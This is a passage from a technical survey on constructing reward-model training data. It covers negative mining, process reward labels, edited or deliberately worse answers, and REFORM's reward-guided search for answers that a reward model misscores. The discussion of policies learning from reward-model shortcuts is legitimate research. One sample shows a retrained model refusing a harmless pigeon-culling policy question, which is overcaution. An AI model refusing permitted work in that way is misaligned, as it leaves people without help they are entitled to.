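Later pipelines often avoid the hardest failures. *AceMath* (2024) ranks the candidates with a reward model, then draws positives from the 14 highest-scored correct answers and negatives from the 14 lowest-scored incorrect ones. Low-scored failures are less likely to be correct answers whose format the checking program misread. *Confidence as a Reward* (2025), which turns a language model into a reward model, samples 30 solutions per question and keeps the pairs of correct and incorrect solutions with the largest gap in the model's confidence. Both rules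 leave out many of the confident wrong answers that are most important for a reward model to reject.

### Which step went wrong

A pipeline that checks only final answers treats a correct answer as a positive even when the reasoning behind it is flawed. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) reports a check of 2,000 samples from a 7-billion-parameter maths model, in which the language model Claude judged that 26% of the answers with a correct result contained flawed reasoning.

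In *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* (NeurIPS 2024), Setlur, Garg and colleagues examined what this does to a policy. They had GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro write between 8,000 and 128,000 new maths problems with solutions, and fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on them. They then sampled correct solutions from a fine-tuned model and trained on those instead, which worked as well as doubling the number of problems. But when they kept the problems fixed and added more correct solutions, the gains stopped, and accuracy fell on the easier problems.

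Setlur and colleagues attribute the decline to spurious steps, which are wrong or irrelevant steps in solutions that still reach the right answer. In one of their examples, four apples and three pears cost $25, seven apples and six pears cost $49, and the task is to find the price of an apple. Doubling the first equation and subtracting the second gives $1. Adding the equations is valid but doesn't help find the price. If a solution adds them and still reaches $1, a policy trained to imitate it also learns the useless step. To test this explanation, they took correct solutions and inserted steps that usually led to failure. A policy trained on the altered solutions did worse than the policy that had supplied the originals.

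The value of a step, $Q$, is the chance that the policy reaches the right answer when it continues from there. The step's advantage is the change in that chance:

$$A(y_i)=Q(x,y_{1:i})-Q(x,y_{1:i-1})$$

Suppose the policy succeeds 70% of the time after writing down the two equations. If adding them lowers this to 30%, that step has an advantage of −0.4. If doubling the first equation instead raises it to 90%, that step has an advantage of +0.2. Developers can estimate these values by sampling continuations from each point.

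Setlur and colleagues used such estimates to find the "first pit" in a failed solution, the first step from which the policy usually can't recover. They used the solution up to and including that step as the rejected response in DPO. This scheme comes from *Self-Explore* (2024), another method for training a policy. With these per-step negatives, the policy reached an error rate that ordinary fine-tuning needed about eight times as many training problems to match. When they used entire failed solutions as the rejected responses, DPO did no better than ordinary fine-tuning.

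Training on a pair of entire solutions favours every step of the correct one and penalises every step of the failed one, including the good steps. For an idealised version of their method, Setlur and colleagues prove that DPO on per-step pairs has the same optimum as training in which each step's weight grows exponentially with its advantage. The version they ran only approximates this, and it depends on a starting model that hasn't memorised its training data. In a toy path-finding task, per-step negatives from an over-trained model gave no gain, because the model's continuations followed the memorised pattern and so gave poor estimates of each step's value.

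The eightfold figure is measured in problems and excludes the compute used to sample all the continuations. The comparison with entire solutions also changes two things at once, because cutting a failed solution short removes both its later steps and its closing statement. *Self-Explore* reports that performance dropped sharply when the rejected response kept its conclusion, possibly because "The answer is X" and "The answer is Y" are so similar. Some of the gain may therefore come from removing the closing statement.

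An ordinary reward model couldn't safely train on these pairs, because every rejected text stops partway through and every chosen text is complete. The model could rank every pair correctly by checking whether the solution is finished.

### Wrong answers as a yardstick for steps

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, so it can use information about where a solution went wrong. Its training data needs a label for every step. The usual automatic method samples several continuations from each step and records how many succeed, which takes a lot of compute.

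Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, calculate the label from the model's own probabilities. For each question $q$ they take the correct answer $A$ and sample $M=4$ wrong answers $\tilde A_m$ from the labelling model. The label for step $s_i$ is

$$r_i=\log\frac{p(A|q,s_i)}{p(A|q)}-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log\frac{p(\tilde A_m|q,s_i)}{p(\tilde A_m|q)}$$

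The first term measures how much the step raises the probability of the correct answer, and the second measures how much it raises the probability of the wrong answers on average. The method uses the wrong answers only to calculate labels, not as rejected responses.

Suppose 16:00 is the only wrong answer in the train question, and the step "95 minutes is 1 hour 35 minutes" raises the probability of 16:15 from 0.2 to 0.6 and lowers that of 16:00 from 0.3 to 0.1. The label is 1.1 + 1.1 = 2.2. A step that only states that a time will follow might raise 16:15 from 0.2 to 0.3 and 16:00 from 0.3 to 0.45. Both probabilities grow by half, so the label is 0, although the first term alone would have given the step a positive label.

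Lee and colleagues labelled 80,000 solutions and trained a 4-billion-parameter process reward model on them. Their labelling method took 84% less time and generated 98% fewer tokens than sampling eight continuations per step. The model's F1 score for finding the first wrong step in a solution, which combines accuracy on flawed and on correct solutions, was 34.6, compared with 27.7 for a model trained on sampled labels. When choosing among eight solutions to each problem in a standard maths test, it reached 48.2% accuracy, compared with 45.4% for the model trained on sampled labels.

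Most of this comes from the wrong answers. The area under the ROC curve is the chance that a correct step scores higher than an incorrect one, so guessing yields 0.5. It was 0.42 with only the correct-answer term, 0.73 with only the wrong-answer term, and 0.77 with both. The number of wrong answers mattered little, and using just one gave the best accuracy on the maths test. Lee and colleagues suggest that averaging over several wrong answers dilutes the contrast with the hardest one.

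### Failures without an answer key

Open-ended prompts, such as a request for advice on insomnia, have no final answer to check, so Liu, Song and colleagues (2024) replaced the verifier with a measure of similarity in *Extensive Self-Contrast Enables Feedback-Free Language Model Alignment*. They started with one good reference answer per prompt and sampled 32 answers from the policy, or 64 when they needed 16 negatives. An embedding model turned each answer and the reference into vectors, and they compared the direction of each answer's vector with that of the reference. On two general chat datasets, they treated the least similar quarter of the answers as negatives and trained the policy, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, with DPO, without training a reward model.

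| Training of the policy | MT-Bench, UltraChat prompts | MT-Bench, Nectar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on reference answers | 5.90 | 6.78 |
| DPO on ordinary preference pairs | 6.64 | 7.22 |
| 1 self-generated negative per prompt | 6.75 | 7.28 |
| 8 self-generated negatives | 6.88 | 7.39 |
| 16 self-generated negatives | 6.87 | 7.41 |

MT-Bench scores conversation out of 10. Most of the gain came from adding the first negative, and going from eight negatives to sixteen made almost no difference.

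Liu and colleagues offer a theory of why extra negatives help and why they stop helping. They assume that good answers to a prompt resemble each other while bad ones vary, so the noise in a training update comes mostly from the negatives, and averaging over more of them reduces it. Suppose the two sources of noise are uncorrelated and the negatives' noise has three times the standard deviation of the positives'. An update from one positive and eight negatives is then as precise as one averaged over 4.7 ordinary pairs, each with one positive and one negative. Sixteen negatives raise this to 6.4, but it can't exceed 10 however many are added, because the noise from the single positive remains. The calculation ignores differences between prompts, and more failed answers to one prompt can't replace prompts missing from the data.

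Similarity to the reference answer is a rough substitute for correctness. Liu and colleagues measured label quality with a separate reward model, counting a negative as valid if it scored below the reference. A larger proportion of the negatives were valid when they kept fewer answers, choosing those least similar to the reference. But when they kept only a sixteenth of the answers, the trained policy got worse, because answers that far from the reference were often off-topic and too easy to reject.

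The filter also probably discards near misses. The one in the train example differs from the correct answer only in the time, so it would rank among the most similar. With eight negatives, the grade-school maths score rose from 41.2% to 47.9% on the Nectar prompts but fell from 38.7% to 37.6% on UltraChat, where ordinary preference pairs had raised it to 40.6%.

### How many prompts give a pair

A prompt gives a pair only if its samples include both a success and a failure. If the policy succeeds with probability $p$ on each of $N$ independent attempts, all of them succeed with probability $p^N$ and all fail with probability $(1-p)^N$. The chance of a usable prompt is therefore

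$$1-p^N-(1-p)^N$$

*MGE-PO* (2026) gives this formula for reinforcement learning methods that compare each answer with the others in its group. These methods get no signal from a group whose rewards are all identical. The paper proves that the chance of getting differing rewards in a group is highest at a pass rate of 50% and zero at 0% and 100%.

| Pass rate | 6 samples | 16 samples | 64 samples | Answers needed per usable prompt, in groups of 16 |
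|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 16 |
| 80% | 74% | 97% | over 99.9% | 16 |
| 95% | 26% | 56% | 96% | 29 |
| 99% | 6% | 15% | 47% | 108 |
| 99.9% | 0.6% | 1.6% | 6% | about 1,000 |

A prompt with a 5% pass rate gives the same figures as one with a 95% pass rate. The last column is $N$ divided by the chance of a usable group, which is the expected number of answers sampled per usable group. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) shows that this number is always at least one divided by the probability of the rarer outcome, so at a 99% pass rate it is at least 100 for any group size.

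A policy's average accuracy is a poor predictor of how many prompts will be usable. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, sampled 128 answers to each of 7,500 maths questions from a small reasoning model that was right 82.6% of the time. The model never failed on 2,455 questions, a third of the set, and failed between one and seven times in 128 on another 2,147. If those frequencies are the true failure rates, the chance that sixteen samples would include a failure ranges from 12% to 59% across the questions in the second group. If every question had the average pass rate, sixteen samples would produce a pair for 95% of them.

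Sampling can produce too few wrong answers or too few correct ones. *Self-Explore* lost many questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, because fewer than four of the 100 samples for each were wrong. On MATH, a set of competition problems, correct answers were scarce instead.

The remaining pairs overrepresent prompts of medium difficulty. Suppose a developer draws sixteen samples for each of 3,000 prompts, with 1,000 prompts at each of three pass rates, 50%, 95% and 99%. About 1,000, 560 and 150 of them, respectively, are usable because they have at least one success and one failure. If the developer matches every success with every failure, the average number of pairs per prompt is $N(N-1)p(1-p)$ for $N$ samples and pass rate $p$, which gives 60, 11.4 and 2.4. Keeping all these pairs produces a training set with 81% of its pairs from the 50% prompts and 3% from the 99% prompts.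 Taking one pair from each usable prompt changes those shares to 59% and 9%, but still excludes the unusable prompts.

The reward model's training data therefore contains few wrong answers to questions that are easy for the policy, although the reward model still has to score answers to them. At a 99% pass rate, 15% of best-of-16 batches contain at least one wrong answer, so a reward model that always preferred the wrong answer would raise the error rate from 1% to 15%. Easy prompts also tend to share topics, so the training data may lose whole kinds of question when they are missing. Where real failures are rare, verifier errors make up a larger share of the recorded failures.

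### Finding more failures

The most direct remedy for prompts that yield no failed answers is to sample more answers, but the returns diminish. Xiong, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforce-Ada*, studied a small maths model partway through reinforcement learning. Increasing the number of answers per prompt from 4 to 256 only reduced the share of prompts with all correct answers from 35.3% to 10.2%.

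A developer can save compute by sampling more only where necessary. Xiong and colleagues do this when training a policy, either by giving more samples to prompts with low estimated pass rates or by sampling until they have enough correct answers. Finding negatives on easy prompts requires the opposite rule. Kim and colleagues sample 16 answers, continue only if all are correct, and stop at the first failure or after 128 attempts. This reduced their search from 3.32 billion tokens to 0.64 billion.

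Using harder prompts lowers the pass rate without extra sampling per prompt. However, it requires new questions with reliable answers, and finding the ones the policy gets right about half the time also takes sampling. The mistakes collected this way come from hard questions, so mistakes on easy questions are still missing.

Kim and colleagues instead make the easy questions harder by cutting off a rare failed answer partway and having the policy continue from there. They try nine cutting points and pick the one where the success rate is closest to 50%. Training the policy on the resulting prompts raised its average accuracy on five maths tests from 40.6% to 44.5%. Ordinary training on the same questions gave 40.7%, and training on an equal number of new, medium-difficulty questions gave 44.0%. Always cutting at the halfway point, which avoids the search, gave 44.3%.

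This method still needs one natural failure per question, so it can't be used on the 2,455 questions that have none. The policy also became less likely to follow a good start. When given the first 30% of a correct solution, its accuracy rose by 12 points, compared with 20 for the original model. Training a reward model on such data would carry a related risk, since every chosen answer would open with a mistake and then recover from it.

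Raising the sampling temperature makes failures more frequent on any prompt. The temperature divides the scores of the possible next words, as it divides the scores in the contrastive loss, so raising it makes unlikely words more probable. Suppose an answer depends on one word, which the policy gets right 99% of the time at a temperature of 1. At 1.5 it gets the word right 95.5% of the time, and the chance of at least one failure in sixteen samples rises from 15% to 52%. But the higher temperature also affects every other word. Many of the extra failures will be slips or incoherent passages that the policy would rarely produce at its normal setting, and these may be easy for a reward model to reject.

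When sampling doesn't produce enough failures, developers can write them. If the labelling model keeps answering an easy question correctly, Lee and colleagues make wrong answers by swapping an arithmetic operator or flipping a sign. They exclude extremely difficult problems, where every step would get a reward of zero. Editing an answer takes almost no compute and works at any pass rate, but the programmer chooses the mistake, and the policy may never make it.

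## Editing good answers, or writing bad ones on request

Developers can create a rejected response by changing a detail in a good answer, such as replacing 16:15 with 16:05 in the train example. They can also ask a language model for a worse answer, which might produce "Some time after four, probably. Check with the station." Editing isolates one error, but a model asked for a worse answer can introduce unplanned errors and change the tone, length and style. A reward model may then learn to recognise those changes instead of the error.

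### Changing one fact

Li and colleagues, whose example turned a red fence blue, applied five editing rules, or operators, to human captions. One set of 15,000 pairs had this mix:

| Operator | Rejected caption | Share of pairs | Length relative to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single substitution | One colour, number or spatial word changes | 50% | 100% |
| Full substitution | Every such word changes | 15% | 100% |
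| Splice | The opening stays, and the rest comes from another image's caption | 17% | 82% |
| Shuffle | The sentences change order, and about 30% of them disappear | 10% | 69% |
| Swap | The whole caption comes from another image | 8% | 110% |

A program builds 22,000 such pairs in ten seconds on one processor core. Nobody has to label them, because the original always counts as the better caption. That assumption is weakest for shuffling, since a shuffled caption is disordered and incomplete but may contain nothing false.

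Subtler edits did not clearly produce better scorers. Li and colleagues trained three scorers on the same captions, with one word, three words or every editable word (13.6 on average) changed. Accuracy on unseen edits rose from 82% to 99.6% as the edits became more obvious, but overall accuracy on two benchmarks changed by less than a percentage point. The scorer trained on single-word edits did better on one benchmark's general questions, with 63.0% against 54.7% for the one trained on full edits, but that category has only 181 pairs.

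They also compared edits with RLAIF-V, a public collection of preference pairs about images built using AI feedback. Each scorer started from the same 2-billion-parameter model and trained once on 15,000 pairs. VL-RewardBench, one of the test sets, shares 326 of its 1,247 items with RLAIF-V, so the last column excludes them.

| Training pairs | Part of the model trained | Multimodal RewardBench, five categories | VL-RewardBench | VL-RewardBench without the overlap |
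|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word substitutions | Linear layer | 57.4% | 70.9% | 74.7% |
| All five operators | Linear layer | 58.4% | 67.9% | – |
| RLAIF-V | Linear layer | 54.4% | 66.0% | 67.2% |
| RLAIF-V | Whole language model | 61.3% | 73.5% | 72.7% |

Edits worked better than curated pairs only when training was limited to the linear layer. That layer learned almost nothing from the curated pairs, ordering just 55% of unseen ones correctly. When the whole language model was trainable, the curated pairs did better on the first benchmark and about as well on the second. Both datasets had the same number of pairs, but the captions were longer and gave the scorer more than twice as many tokens. The experiment supports using edits as cheap training data for a small scoring layer, but it is much weaker evidence that they are better than curated preferences in general.

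### Asking for a worse answer

Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023), in *RLCD*, had a language model answer each prompt twice, once with a note asking for a harmless response and once with a note asking for a harmful one. They labelled the answer to the "harmless" note as chosen, without checking it. They worded the two notes almost identically so that the answers would differ mainly in harmfulness.

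The usual alternative was reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model answers the same prompt twice and a model then judges which answer is better. The two answers are often about equally good, and a weak judge labels such pairs inaccurately. Yang and colleagues accepted easier pairs in exchange for more accurate labels.

They checked the resulting reward models against 2,000 human-labelled comparisons. With data from LLaMA-7B, an early open model, RLCD's reward model agreed with people on harmlessness 52.4% of the time and RLAIF's 35.6%. With data from the 30-billion-parameter version, the figures were 55.9% and 45.7%. RLCD's model was clearly better than RLAIF's on harmlessness, but not much better than chance, which is 50%. On helpfulness, RLCD led by 3.8 points at the smaller size and 0.5 at the larger.

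A further control kept RLCD's answers but replaced their labels with the language model's own judgements. With LLaMA-7B, GPT-4 preferred the policy trained on the original labels in 86% of harmlessness comparisons. With the 30-billion-parameter model, the figure fell to 55%, and on story outlines GPT-4 preferred the policy trained on the new labels. The original labels helped most when the model could write a bad answer on request but could not reliably recognise one. Current models are far better judges, so this advantage has probably shrunk.

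The labels can also be wrong, because a model may misread the note, or write a good answer by chance when asked for a bad one, as *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) points out. That paper's method adds a score from the model itself to check each pair.

*Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to get a bad answer without asking for one. A model rewrites the user's instruction into a similar but different one, then answers the new instruction as well as it can. That answer becomes the rejected response to the original instruction. For the train question, the altered version might ask when the traveller should leave home, and a careful answer to that would be a poor reply to "When do I arrive?"

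"Self-Taught Evaluators" trained a judge on pairs in which the worse response was a sincere answer to an altered version of the instruction. The judge is a language model that compares two responses, writes out its reasoning and names the better one. It attempted each pair up to 15 times and was trained on an attempt that reached the expected verdict. Over five rounds, its accuracy on RewardBench rose from 75.4% to 88.3%. After one round of training, accuracy was 83.8% with altered instructions and 80.7% with bad answers written on request. A sincere answer to the wrong question probably shows fewer signs of being deliberately bad.

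The same training with HelpSteer2, a set of about 10,000 human annotations, gave 85.6% after one round and 87.0% after further rounds. The generated pairs did slightly better overall, although the human data remained ahead on reasoning. Most of the gain from the generated pairs came in safety and Chat Hard. Accuracy on Chat Hard rose from 58.9% to 84.2%, but many of its pairs have a rejected response that answers a slightly different instruction, so the test resembled the training data. On MT-Bench, agreement with human comparisons of ordinary model answers rose only from 77.8% to 78.9%.

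### When the author gives the answer away

To test the effect of pairing responses from different sources, Li and colleagues trained a scorer with human captions as the chosen responses and the policy's captions of the same images as the rejected ones. The scorer picked the better response 36% of the time on Multimodal RewardBench, where guessing would give 50%. When it chose among sixteen captions, its pick mentioned an object that wasn't in the image in 41% to 43% of cases, compared with 37% to 41% for a random choice.

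The weights in the training loss explain this. Suppose the human caption is more accurate in 30% of pairs, the policy's caption is more accurate in 10%, and the rest are tied. The average difference in accuracy is 0.2, but the difference in authorship is 1 in every pair. If a linear scorer starts from zero, all pairs have equal weight, and its first update moves five times as far towards authorship as towards accuracy. It soon orders every pair correctly by author. As the probability of misordering approaches zero, so do the weights, which leaves almost no gradient for learning about accuracy.

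Models wrote both responses in each benchmark pair, so the scorer could not pick out a human-written one. It still ranked answers higher the less they resembled the policy's writing. Reversing all its rankings would have given 64% accuracy, so the traits it had learned to penalise were more common in the better answers.

A control shows that the problem was a difference in authorship between the chosen and rejected responses, not model-written text in itself. When the policy's own caption was the chosen response and an edited copy of it was the rejected one, accuracy was 68.9%, about the same as with edited human captions.

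Captions swapped from other images avoid a difference in authorship. But the model trained only on them scored 55.9% on the benchmark, down from 56.3% before training, despite reaching 99% training accuracy. That drop is too small to prove harm. The model trained on mixed edits scored 58.2%. In the safety category, which is sensitive to length, it scored 45.1%, compared with 22.4% for the model trained on swapped captions.

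A similar failure occurs in text. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained six language models on 10,000 safety prompts with DPO. In one version, GPT-4o wrote every chosen response and the model under training wrote every rejected one. The loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, and a linear classifier could tell the chosen responses from the rejected ones. These policies were easier to trick into answering harmful requests than policies trained only on their own responses, where a reward model picked the best as chosen and the worst as rejected.

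Those two versions also assign labels differently, which might explain part of the gap. But when a reward model picked the best and worst answers from a pool written by several models, safety was between that of the two versions, which suggests that who wrote the answers matters. All the versions performed about equally on five general tests, so those tests would not have exposed the problem. The experiment measured policies, and a separate reward model might respond differently to the same pairs.

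Developers can check for this kind of shortcut before training. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a set of constructed response pairs, reports that no classifier trained to guess the chosen response from style alone exceeded 65% accuracy. That is reassuring compared with near-perfect separation, but style still partly predicts the label.

### Making style uninformative

A language model can make edits that simple text rules cannot. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) includes a prompt for a model to rewrite a response so that it shows one named type of failure but still looks natural. The model then grades the rewrite against each item on a checklist, with full, half or no credit. A rewrite may fail only some items, so the labels can record partial correctness.

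Such rewrites can still change length or tone along with the intended flaw. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) had a language model identify qualities that matter in an answer, such as factual accuracy, and rewrite answers to improve or degrade one quality at a time. To counter the unintended changes, they also placed pairs of answers under an unrelated question, such as two answers about train times under a question about pruning roses. They labelled each pair a tie because neither answer is useful there, whatever its length or tone.

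For a tie, the target probability is one half. With $d$ as the score gap, cross-entropy becomes

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(d)-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-d)$$

The loss has derivative $\sigma(d)-\tfrac{1}{2}$, so it is lowest when the two scores are equal. Srivastava and colleagues kept the generated pairs that an earlier reward model got wrong or was unsure about. Average accuracy on RewardBench rose by up to 5.4 points, and safety accuracy by up to 13.2. These gains come from the edits, ties and filtering together. Ties can still leave a length bias in place, because a flexible scorer could ignore length when both answers are irrelevant and favour longer answers when they are relevant.

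Fan and colleagues got a similar balance without any labelling by using each true continuation in a batch of web passages as a negative for every other opening. Suppose a scorer's ratings depend only on the continuations, and it rates A above B. That ranking is correct for A's opening but wrong by the same margin for B's. Adding the two losses gives twice the tie formula above, so the best such scorer rates A and B equally. A scorer can do better only if its ratings also depend on how well a continuation fits its opening.

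Using more negatives improved the results. Training on 11 million tokens of text gave a gain of 7.7 points on RewardBench 2 with batches of 32 passages, which give each opening 31 negatives, but only 1.0 point with batches of 8.

The benefit was smaller when Fan and colleagues used a reward model to train a policy. A 3-billion-parameter policy improved from 26.8% to 42.0% on competition maths, but it still reached 39.9% when they repeated the run with an untrained version of the reward model. Only about 2 of the 15 points can be credited to what the reward model learned from web pages.

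### Small edits to an agent's record

An agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as a flight search. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, including messages, tool calls and tool results. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Plan-RewardBench, a test with 1,171 pairs of trajectories. About 70% of the trajectories come from real runs by several models, 22% from small edits by a language model and 8% from fixed rules that insert an error.

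The small edits started from trajectories that had received top scores. The editing model had to introduce one type of flaw by changing only the text visible to the user, so every tool call and result stayed the same. For example, if a traveller asks for a flight to Rome and later adds that she must arrive before noon, the edited trajectory might contain the same search results but recommend an afternoon flight. A scorer can reject it only by noticing the added requirement.

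Wang, Hu and colleagues discarded edits that changed the user's request, accidentally contradicted the tool results, or made the pair easy to tell apart by length or formatting. A panel of language models scored each trajectory, and a separate check compared the two sides of each pair directly. Two people then judged a sample of 291 pairs. Their agreement ranged from 0.71 to 0.86 across the four kinds of task, measured by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

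The best language-model judge averaged 70.0% and the best reward model 69.2%. Both often rewarded an agent for calling unnecessary tools or repeating a failed call. These averages combine edited trajectories and real failures, so they don't show whether the near misses were harder.

Length control worked in most of the benchmark but failed in its 51 safety pairs, where the chosen trajectories average 1,219 tokens and the rejected ones 2,233. The language-model judges' accuracy on these pairs ranged from 41% to 85%, and some of that spread may reflect how each judge treats length.

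Other developers avoid edits altogether. *OSReward* (2026) deliberately collected many real failed runs from agents that operate a computer, then used several judges to filter out runs that failed because the environment had blocked the agent. This takes far more computing than changing a sentence, but it yields failures that agents actually produce.

### Do edits remove the shortcuts?

Changing one word keeps the author, style and length the same within a pair, so none of them can reveal the label, but it doesn't train the scorer to ignore them. Li and colleagues' 2-billion-parameter scorer favored shorter responses, while their 8-billion-parameter scorer favored longer ones. This had a large effect on the safety category of Multimodal RewardBench, where the smaller scorer got 99.8% and the larger one 18.7%. In repeated smaller runs, the correlation between score and response length was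 −0.57 for the 2-billion-parameter scorer and +0.44 for the 8-billion-parameter one.

Neither result measures safety. Splicing and shuffling tend to shorten the rejected caption, which should teach a scorer to prefer longer text, but the smaller scorer learned to prefer shorter text. The artefact changed which scorer looked better. The smaller one led by 70.8% to 65.9% overall, but the larger one led by 65.8% to 60.2% on the five categories that Li and colleagues consider informative.

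Recognising an edit is also easier than choosing a truthful answer. Li and colleagues added altered copies of captions to the sets of sixteen their scorers ranked. Every scorer ranked an original above its altered copy at least 93% of the time, but their top-ranked captions mentioned nonexistent objects about as often as the single caption the policy would normally produce.

An altered copy differs from its original only in the error, whereas two independent captions differ in many ways. The error lowered the score by only 0.3 to 1.1 standard deviations of the scores within a set. If accuracy raises one caption's score by half a standard deviation, and both scores otherwise vary independently along a bell curve, the accurate caption scores higher only about 64% of the time. With fourteen more captions in the set, it has little chance of scoring highest.

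The choice of operators probably contributes too. The word substitutions change colours, numbers and positions but never add an object. Splices and swaps add objects, but they insert whole passages about another scene, and these are much easier to spot than one invented cup on a table. In the train example, an operator that changes the arrival time would produce 16:05, but not the friendly answer that treats 95 minutes as just under an hour and a half. A developer could add a rule for that mistake after seeing it. Li and colleagues' scorers chose captions more truthful than the policy's usual one only after training on the policy's own verified mistakes.

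## Searching for responses a reward model scores wrongly

Edited answers and ordinary samples often fail to expose a reward model's errors. Developers can search for those errors more directly by using the model's scores to guide the generation of new text. Good answers should also score highly, so developers need separate evidence that a high-scoring answer is bad, which they then use to label it for training. The REFORM method uses the kind of policy that wrote the answer as evidence, while Adv-RM uses a low score from a second reward model.

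### Choosing words by their score

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reward-guided decoding, the policy proposes several next tokens, the reward model scores the text so far with each one added, and those scores influence which token comes next. Developers normally use this to improve a policy's answers without retraining it. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, used it to write answers that their reward model scores wrongly.

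REFORM searches in two directions. To find good answers with low scores, it starts from a policy trained on the preference data, which should write answers of the preferred kind. At each position it takes the policy's five most probable next tokens and picks

$$\arg\min_{y_i}\left[R_\theta(x,y_{\le i})-\alpha\log\pi(y_i|x,y_{<i})\right]$$

$R_\theta$ is the score of the text up to and including the candidate token. The second term, weighted by $\alpha$, grows as the token becomes less probable, which keeps the text fluent.

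Suppose a user asks for the scam message that imitates a bank, the policy has written "I can't help with" so far, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. These are three of the five candidates, with made-up numbers.

| Next word | Probability | Score of the text so far | Score − $\alpha$ log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| that | 0.60 | 1.0 | 1.26 |
| fraud | 0.10 | −0.6 | 0.55 |
| FRAUD | 0.01 | −0.8 | 1.50 |

The search picks "fraud". "FRAUD" would lower the score slightly more, but it is too improbable. The preprint has a plus sign before the fluency term, which would make the search pick "FRAUD" and favour improbable words in general. The version that Pathmanathan and Huang presented at a 2026 workshop has a minus sign, and their code also favours probable words.

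REFORM searches for bad answers that the reward model scores highly. It uses a second policy, trained on the same data with the chosen and rejected labels swapped, and picks each token to maximise $R_\theta+\alpha\log\pi$, where $R_\theta$ is the reward model's score, $\pi$ is the probability the second policy gives the token, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second term.

Both searches score unfinished text, but the reward model was trained on complete answers. Ideally, the search would average the score over all possible continuations, but this would take far too much computation.

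The published code also follows the formula only loosely. It turns the two terms into probabilities, adds them, and draws the next token from a softmax of the sum at a temperature of 0.6. Each probability is at most 1, so even a candidate that scores highest on both terms has at most an 88% chance of being drawn, and the other four share the rest. This probably explains why many of the resulting answers contain garbled words.

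Pathmanathan and Huang compared REFORM's search with random changes to a response and with prompts asking a language model to change a named quality such as clarity. Neither alternative uses the reward model's scores while generating text. Both found bad answers with high scores about as well as REFORM did, but mostly failed to find good answers with low scores. Without instructions to look for them, REFORM also found errors involving other languages in a reward model based on Qwen2.5 14B, but not in one based on Mistral 7B. Considering ten or more tokens at each position, instead of five, uncovered more high-scoring bad answers but made the text less readable.

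### Retraining on the errors

REFORM applies the search to a small part of the training data:

1. Rank the original preference pairs by their Bradley–Terry loss and take the 5% with the lowest loss.
2. Write a low-scoring variant of each chosen response and a high-scoring variant of each rejected one.
3. Keep a variant of the chosen response only if it scores below the original rejected response, and a variant of the rejected response only if it scores above the original chosen one.
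4. Pair each surviving variant with the original response of the opposite label, add these pairs to the full dataset, and train a new reward model from scratch.

The first step picks the easiest pairs, the reverse of ordinary mining. Pathmanathan and Huang chose them because of earlier evidence that such pairs strongly influence what a reward model learns. The search then turns these easy pairs into hard ones.

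The REFORM experiments used two datasets of human preferences about helpfulness and harm, Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless and Peking University's BeaverTails. REFORM increased the first from 42,537 pairs to 46,790 and the second from 73,907 to 81,297. Both increases are almost exactly 10%, or two new pairs for each selected pair. But the filter should have removed some variants, because the search did not always find a high-scoring bad answer, so the totals may be the planned sizes rather than counts of what passed the filter.

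Retraining from scratch was important. On BeaverTails, the original reward model ordered 68.8% of test pairs correctly. When Pathmanathan and Huang fine-tuned it on the new pairs alone, its accuracy fell to 51.5%, close to guessing. Retraining on the original and new pairs together gave 67.0%. On Helpful-Harmless, retraining lowered accuracy from 63.3% to 62.7%. Each test set had 512 pairs, so the losses from retraining amount to nine and three pairs, too few to show that REFORM harms accuracy on clean data.

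For the robustness tests, a language model rewrote each chosen test response in four ways: padding it with extra words, capitalising its harmful words, repeating them, or misspelling them. Pathmanathan and Huang then measured how much the share of correctly ordered pairs fell. The ACL 2026 version reports that robustness improved by 35% to 45% on average across the two model families. Results for capitalisation were slightly worse after retraining.

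These tests alter only the chosen response, so a reward model can do well by scoring altered text higher whatever its content. One example from BeaverTails suggests that this happened. The prompt asks how to attack a bank's computers, and the chosen answer is harmful but was preferred to another harmful answer. The original model scored the chosen answer 3.3, but −8.4 when its harmful words were repeated. The retrained model scored the unaltered answer 3.4 and the repetitive version 8.8. The test counts this as a success, but a policy trained on that score would learn to comply with such requests.

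Pathmanathan and Huang also used the reward models to choose the best of 16 answers, to train a policy by reinforcement learning, and to label pairs for DPO. The answers stayed about as readable, with small changes in variety, and the language model Gemini rated them less harmful than those produced with the original reward model. But refusals get the best mark on Gemini's scale, and the evaluation didn't measure helpfulness separately, so it can't distinguish a policy that handles risky questions better from one that refuses more often. In one sample, a user with a pigeon problem asked how to draft a culling policy, and the retrained model replied that it might not be allowed to answer directly.

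### When a good policy writes a bad answer

REFORM labels each variant according to which policy wrote it, so the label is wrong whenever a policy trained to write good answers writes a bad one. Two language models rated samples of the variants, and the ratings matched the intended label for most of them. Pathmanathan and Huang then trained on the variants without checking each one, though they suggest developers could add a round of human annotation.

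A policy that is usually reliable may still supply many wrong labels, because the filter keeps only answers with low scores, whether or not those scores are correct. Suppose 95% of the policy's answers are good, and the reward model scores 5% of the good answers and 70% of the bad ones below the original rejected response. Of every 1,000 answers, the filter then keeps 47.5 good ones and 35 bad ones on average, so 42% of the new "good" examples are mislabelled. If a better reward model scores 1% of the good answers and 90% of the bad ones that low, the mislabelled share rises to 83%. Steering may add to the problem, since making an answer worse is one way to lower its score.

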